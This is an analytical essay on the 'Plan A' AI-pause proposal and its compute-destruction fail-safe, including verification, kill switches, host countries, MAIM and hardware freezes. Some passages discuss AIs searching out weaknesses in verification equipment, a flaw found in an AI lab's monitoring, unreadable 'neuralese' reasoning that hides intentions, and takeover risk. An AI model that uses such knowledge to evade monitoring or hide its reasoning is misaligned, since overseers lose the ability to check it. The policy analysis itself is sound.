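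Publishing the logs would probably work well against a company that disguised dangerous training as safety research, since its competitors would be motivated to examine them closely, but it would be much less effective against falsified logs. Forethought expects a serious violator to compromise the verification equipment first, perhaps by using millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses. It proposes that all AIs have safeguards against helping with such attacks, but admits that people strengthening the equipment also have to study its weaknesses.

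Experience in 2026 supports Forethought's worry. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw even in monitoring that OpenAI had built for its own protection. Monitoring a government that is trying to deceive its rival would be harder.

If Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the explosion's speed is right, a rival that noticed within a day in 2040 would still have time to interrupt most of it, but if Forethought's estimate is right, the rival would be too late.

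### Could the rival destroy the compute quickly enough?

The permission signals are the fastest part of the design, because the rival only has to stop sending them. If each signal let the chips run for an hour, they would stop within an hour of the last signal. A shorter interval would give more protection but make accidental shutdowns more common, since shorter breaks in communication could stop the chips.

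But the owner has physical control of the chips and could disable the check before it starts cheating, much as the KU Leuven researchers defeated the memory protection in server processors. If the signals fail, the rival has to rely on the data centers being in an exposed location. Forethought warns that the violator might disrupt the rival's military and fly in troops to defend its data centers. It suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centers, and possibly from the region around the host country.

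Even a quick strike might not destroy what the violator had learned. According to Alexander, Plan A would slow the connections out of each data center so much that copying a model's weights would take decades. That would probably keep the weights inside, but a short description of a better training method could still get out in seconds. The violator could then use the method on its reserve chips.

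A sudden shutdown would also disturb the local power grid, probably more than the American data center losses of July 2026 did, because the sites in Plan A would be far larger. A host country would be wise to keep the sites' power supply separate from everyone else's.

Destroying the data centers would be enough only while new ones take a long time to build. Forethought argues that the rival would also have to destroy the chip factories, and later the robots that could quickly build new factories. Plan A would confine these to special economic zones within the rival's reach. So the fail-safe would eventually threaten most of the physical economy, not just data centers.

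### Would leaders go through with it?

Forethought worries less about detection or speed than about fear of retaliation, which could help a country that breaks the deal. In nuclear deterrence, that fear keeps the peace by discouraging either side from attacking first. But if the US broke a deal to pause AI training, China would hesitate to destroy American data centers because it would then lose its own, and the American project would continue.

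If the US cheated, destroying everything might not help China in the race. With only the reserve stocks left, China would have a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half, and the US might keep whatever it had learned by cheating. American leaders would gain a larger relative advantage from destruction if China cheated. The threat of destruction is therefore more credible against China than against the US, which is a problem for a deal that has to restrain both.

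Kokotajlo agrees that the losses from destruction would be huge, and he wants them to be. If they were small, governments would threaten destruction over tariffs. He wants governments to use it only to stop something worse, such as a rival about to gain superintelligence and the power to conquer them. They would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. In his example of a lesser dispute, a company studies a new way for AIs to learn on the job, which could break existing safety methods. If the company's own government refused to intervene, other countries might threaten that country with tariffs or exclusion from the Olympics.

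Suppose destroying the compute would do a country harm *C*, the catastrophe it fears would do harm *V*, and destroying the compute would lower the chance of that catastrophe by *p*. Leaders who weigh only these things will destroy it if *pV* is greater than *C*. They have to believe that this lowers the risk by more than 10 percentage points if *C* is a tenth of *V*, and by more than 50 if *C* is half of *V*.

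*C* grows quickly in the scenario. According to Hamamoto, AIs and robots do about 20% of all labor, weighted by economic value, in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. The fail-safe therefore weakens as the overhang grows. A threat that leaders would plausibly carry out in 2031 could be almost unbelievable five years later, when an explosion would also be faster.

Kokotajlo concedes that other countries might not act. He imagines a new president who favors AI, some real progress on alignment, and American companies that say they can now reach superintelligence safely. Foreign governments have doubts but think things will probably be fine, so they leave the data centers alone. He considers this better than today's situation, partly because researchers would have had several more years to study the problem. He also argues that the other countries would have acted if the risk were really high.

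That last argument assumes that governments can judge the risk, but Kokotajlo's greatest fear about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. Such an error would affect the decision to destroy the compute as much as the decision to allow the training. The extra years of research are a better argument, but Forethought's point about overhang weakens it, since the chips for a much faster intelligence explosion would also have accumulated during those years.

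Leaders and public opinion would change over the years too. Forethought cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls on its chips as a small example of the pressure a president would face when about to destroy most of the economy. It suggests that, as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems could take over the decision from humans and bomb the data centers when they detect a violation. This would make the threat credible, but it would also allow an AI to wreck the world economy without human approval. The parties would have to trust AI a great deal to accept that, and they would have signed the agreement because they lacked such trust.

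### False alarms and seizure

A government might destroy its rival's compute over a violation that never happened. Kokotajlo accepts that some research will look dangerous to one country and harmless to another. He replies that open logs would let rival companies and independent scientists argue both sides, and that the losses from destruction would deter anyone from acting on a vague suspicion.

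*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedures for making decisions. It praises the plan's openness about AI research, but finds only "half of a deal" in its detailed account of how governments would watch each other and reach a stalemate. The omission is partly intentional. Each country would regulate its own companies, and governments would settle disagreements case by case until a more formal process developed, as the plan's authors hope it would. This is a serious gap for handling false alarms, because two governments that had never agreed on what counts as a violation would have to do so during a crisis.

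A switch that only turned the chips off would do much less harm in a false alarm than one that destroyed them. In one interview Kokotajlo describes chips that stop working when the codes stop, and in the other he describes self-destruct switches. Stopping a one-gigawatt site by mistake for a day would cost about $31 million, by the earlier estimate for idle compute, whereas destroying the site would cost at least $50 billion. Governments could agree to stop the chips first, investigate for a fixed time, and destroy them only if they failed to settle the matter. This delay would fit the early years of the deal better than 2040.

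China might also seize American data centers in Mongolia before their staff could destroy the chips. In Forethought's 2040 figures, that would raise China's share of the world's compute from 20% to as much as 55%. Permission signals alone would not stop China from using the captured chips, because China would be the one sending the codes they need to run. The owner therefore needs its own way to destroy the chips. Kokotajlo's proposal to Lawfare would allow this by giving both countries access to the switches. Each side would want to test such a switch on real hardware before moving its most valuable chips next to a rival.

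### Host countries and additional powers

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the AI 2040 plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests too, and would bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and shares of the profits. He adds that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily produce stability.

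Kokotajlo replies that the plan doesn't depend on those two hosts, and that several countries would probably volunteer. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might otherwise gain little from the technology. In return for hosting American data centers, it could ask for money, a view of what happens inside them, or even part ownership. It would also gain some power over AI, because it could destroy the chips on its own territory.

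He is probably right that money and influence would attract offers, but fewer countries would be suitable than he suggests. A host has to be close to one rival and hard for the other to defend, and it needs power for enormous sites that take years to build in most countries. It also has to accept that a foreign army may invade if a treaty between two other countries fails. In Canada's case, the American army would move against sites in an allied country, though in the scenario Canada helps seize them. American politicians may also object to sending their country's most valuable new industry abroad.

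Additional AI powers make the arrangement harder to balance. Forethought asks where Europe's data centers would go if Europe caught up with the leaders. If some were within reach of the US and others within reach of China, the US could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe could plan a violation together.

A simple alternative would let every major power switch off every site, but each extra power is another government that could act by mistake. If each had a 1% chance a year of wrongly triggering destruction, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years would be about 18% with two powers and 39% with five. Kokotajlo wants the major powers to have this ability and thinks North Korea probably should not. He expects complicated negotiations over who can destroy what, and says it is very plausible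 that they will fail.

### The earlier idea of deterrence by sabotage

Plan A's fail-safe resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025. Under MAIM, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, which could range from cyberattacks on a training project to strikes on its data centers. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes compute destruction as a version of MAIM.

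| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Mutually assured compute destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of a dangerous AI project | Destruction of the other side's new data centers |
| Where the targets are | Mostly at home | Mostly at home | In a third country near the rival |
| Is an agreement necessary? | No | No | Yes |
| If the threatened side does nothing | It suffers an attack without replying | The project continues | The project continues |

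MAIM is easier to start than Plan A because it needs no treaty, host country or new chips. It also allows smaller responses. A state could corrupt one training run and wait to see what happens, whereas Plan A's fail-safe would destroy data centers on both sides. The threat of a limited attack is more believable because the attacker doesn't necessarily lose its own compute.

On the other hand, nobody would have agreed in advance which projects justify an attack or how the attacked country is allowed to respond. Countries would attack targets on each other's soil with less information than Plan A's open logs would provide. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that if a deal collapsed, countries might well fire missiles at each other's data centers anyway. Plan A is meant to prepare a less violent way to disable them.

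Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, compared the plan with an American campaign to sabotage China's AI program and widen the US lead. He estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 50% chance under the sabotage campaign, though he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The comparison is only a rough guide to MAIM, because MAIM aims to keep either side from racing ahead.

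### Freezing hardware and letting software advance

Forethought proposes avoiding the overhang instead of preparing to destroy it. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, then let AI improve slowly through better software. If that agreement broke down, countries could resume building, but expanding the world's compute 100-fold would take nearly four years at the recent growth rate, whereas under Plan A the chips would already exist.

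Forethought also argues that a hardware freeze keeps more options open. If software-based progress turned out to be too dangerous, governments could lift the freeze and build more data centers, although this would take time. Reversing a hardware buildout would mean destroying factories and data centers that people had come to depend on. It therefore makes sense to start with the freeze while nobody knows whether rapid detection and destruction would work.

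The main argument for more hardware is that it can make safer but less efficient AI practical. Many current models reason in text that people can read, which helps researchers notice bad intentions. Future models may instead reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can easily interpret. If readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute for the same result, it would still be practical in a world with plenty of chips, but under a freeze it would slow everything down tenfold.

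Kokotajlo suspects that most of the misalignment risk comes from new kinds of AI rather than larger versions of familiar ones. He also points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. A freeze would limit economic growth too, since there would be fewer chips to run the models.

Better software would also be more useful to covert projects, because they can copy an idea much more easily than a data center. Forethought suggests tighter security and algorithms that work only at very large scale or run poorly on the hardware a covert project is likely to have. These measures might slow leaks, but companies have limited control over which kinds of algorithm work.

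A very efficient algorithm would be a problem for both plans. In an online discussion opened by the AI Futures Project, one critic predicted that researchers would find a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A's openness would spread it everywhere. Destroying data centers would then deter hardly anyone. The critic wanted only people with security clearances to have access to advanced AI research. But another participant noted that the American and Chinese governments would still have the algorithm and could use it secretly. Kokotajlo is open to stricter limits if political support appears, but worries that they would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

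The two camps' views are closer than this might suggest. Forethought leans toward starting with software but is not sure which approach is safer. Kokotajlo said he would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centers and allowed more progress in algorithms. Another participant in the discussion, who had worked on the scenario's publication, thought heavy limits on compute alone could in many cases delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

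Freezing hardware first seems the stronger option for a pause that began soon. It doesn't require swapped data centers, untested switches or a promise to wreck an economy. Its weakness is that algorithms leak, and the leakage gets worse the longer the freeze lasts. The argument for building more chips would be more convincing if inspectors showed that they could detect violations within hours, and if governments showed in small-scale tests that they could shut down each other's sites.
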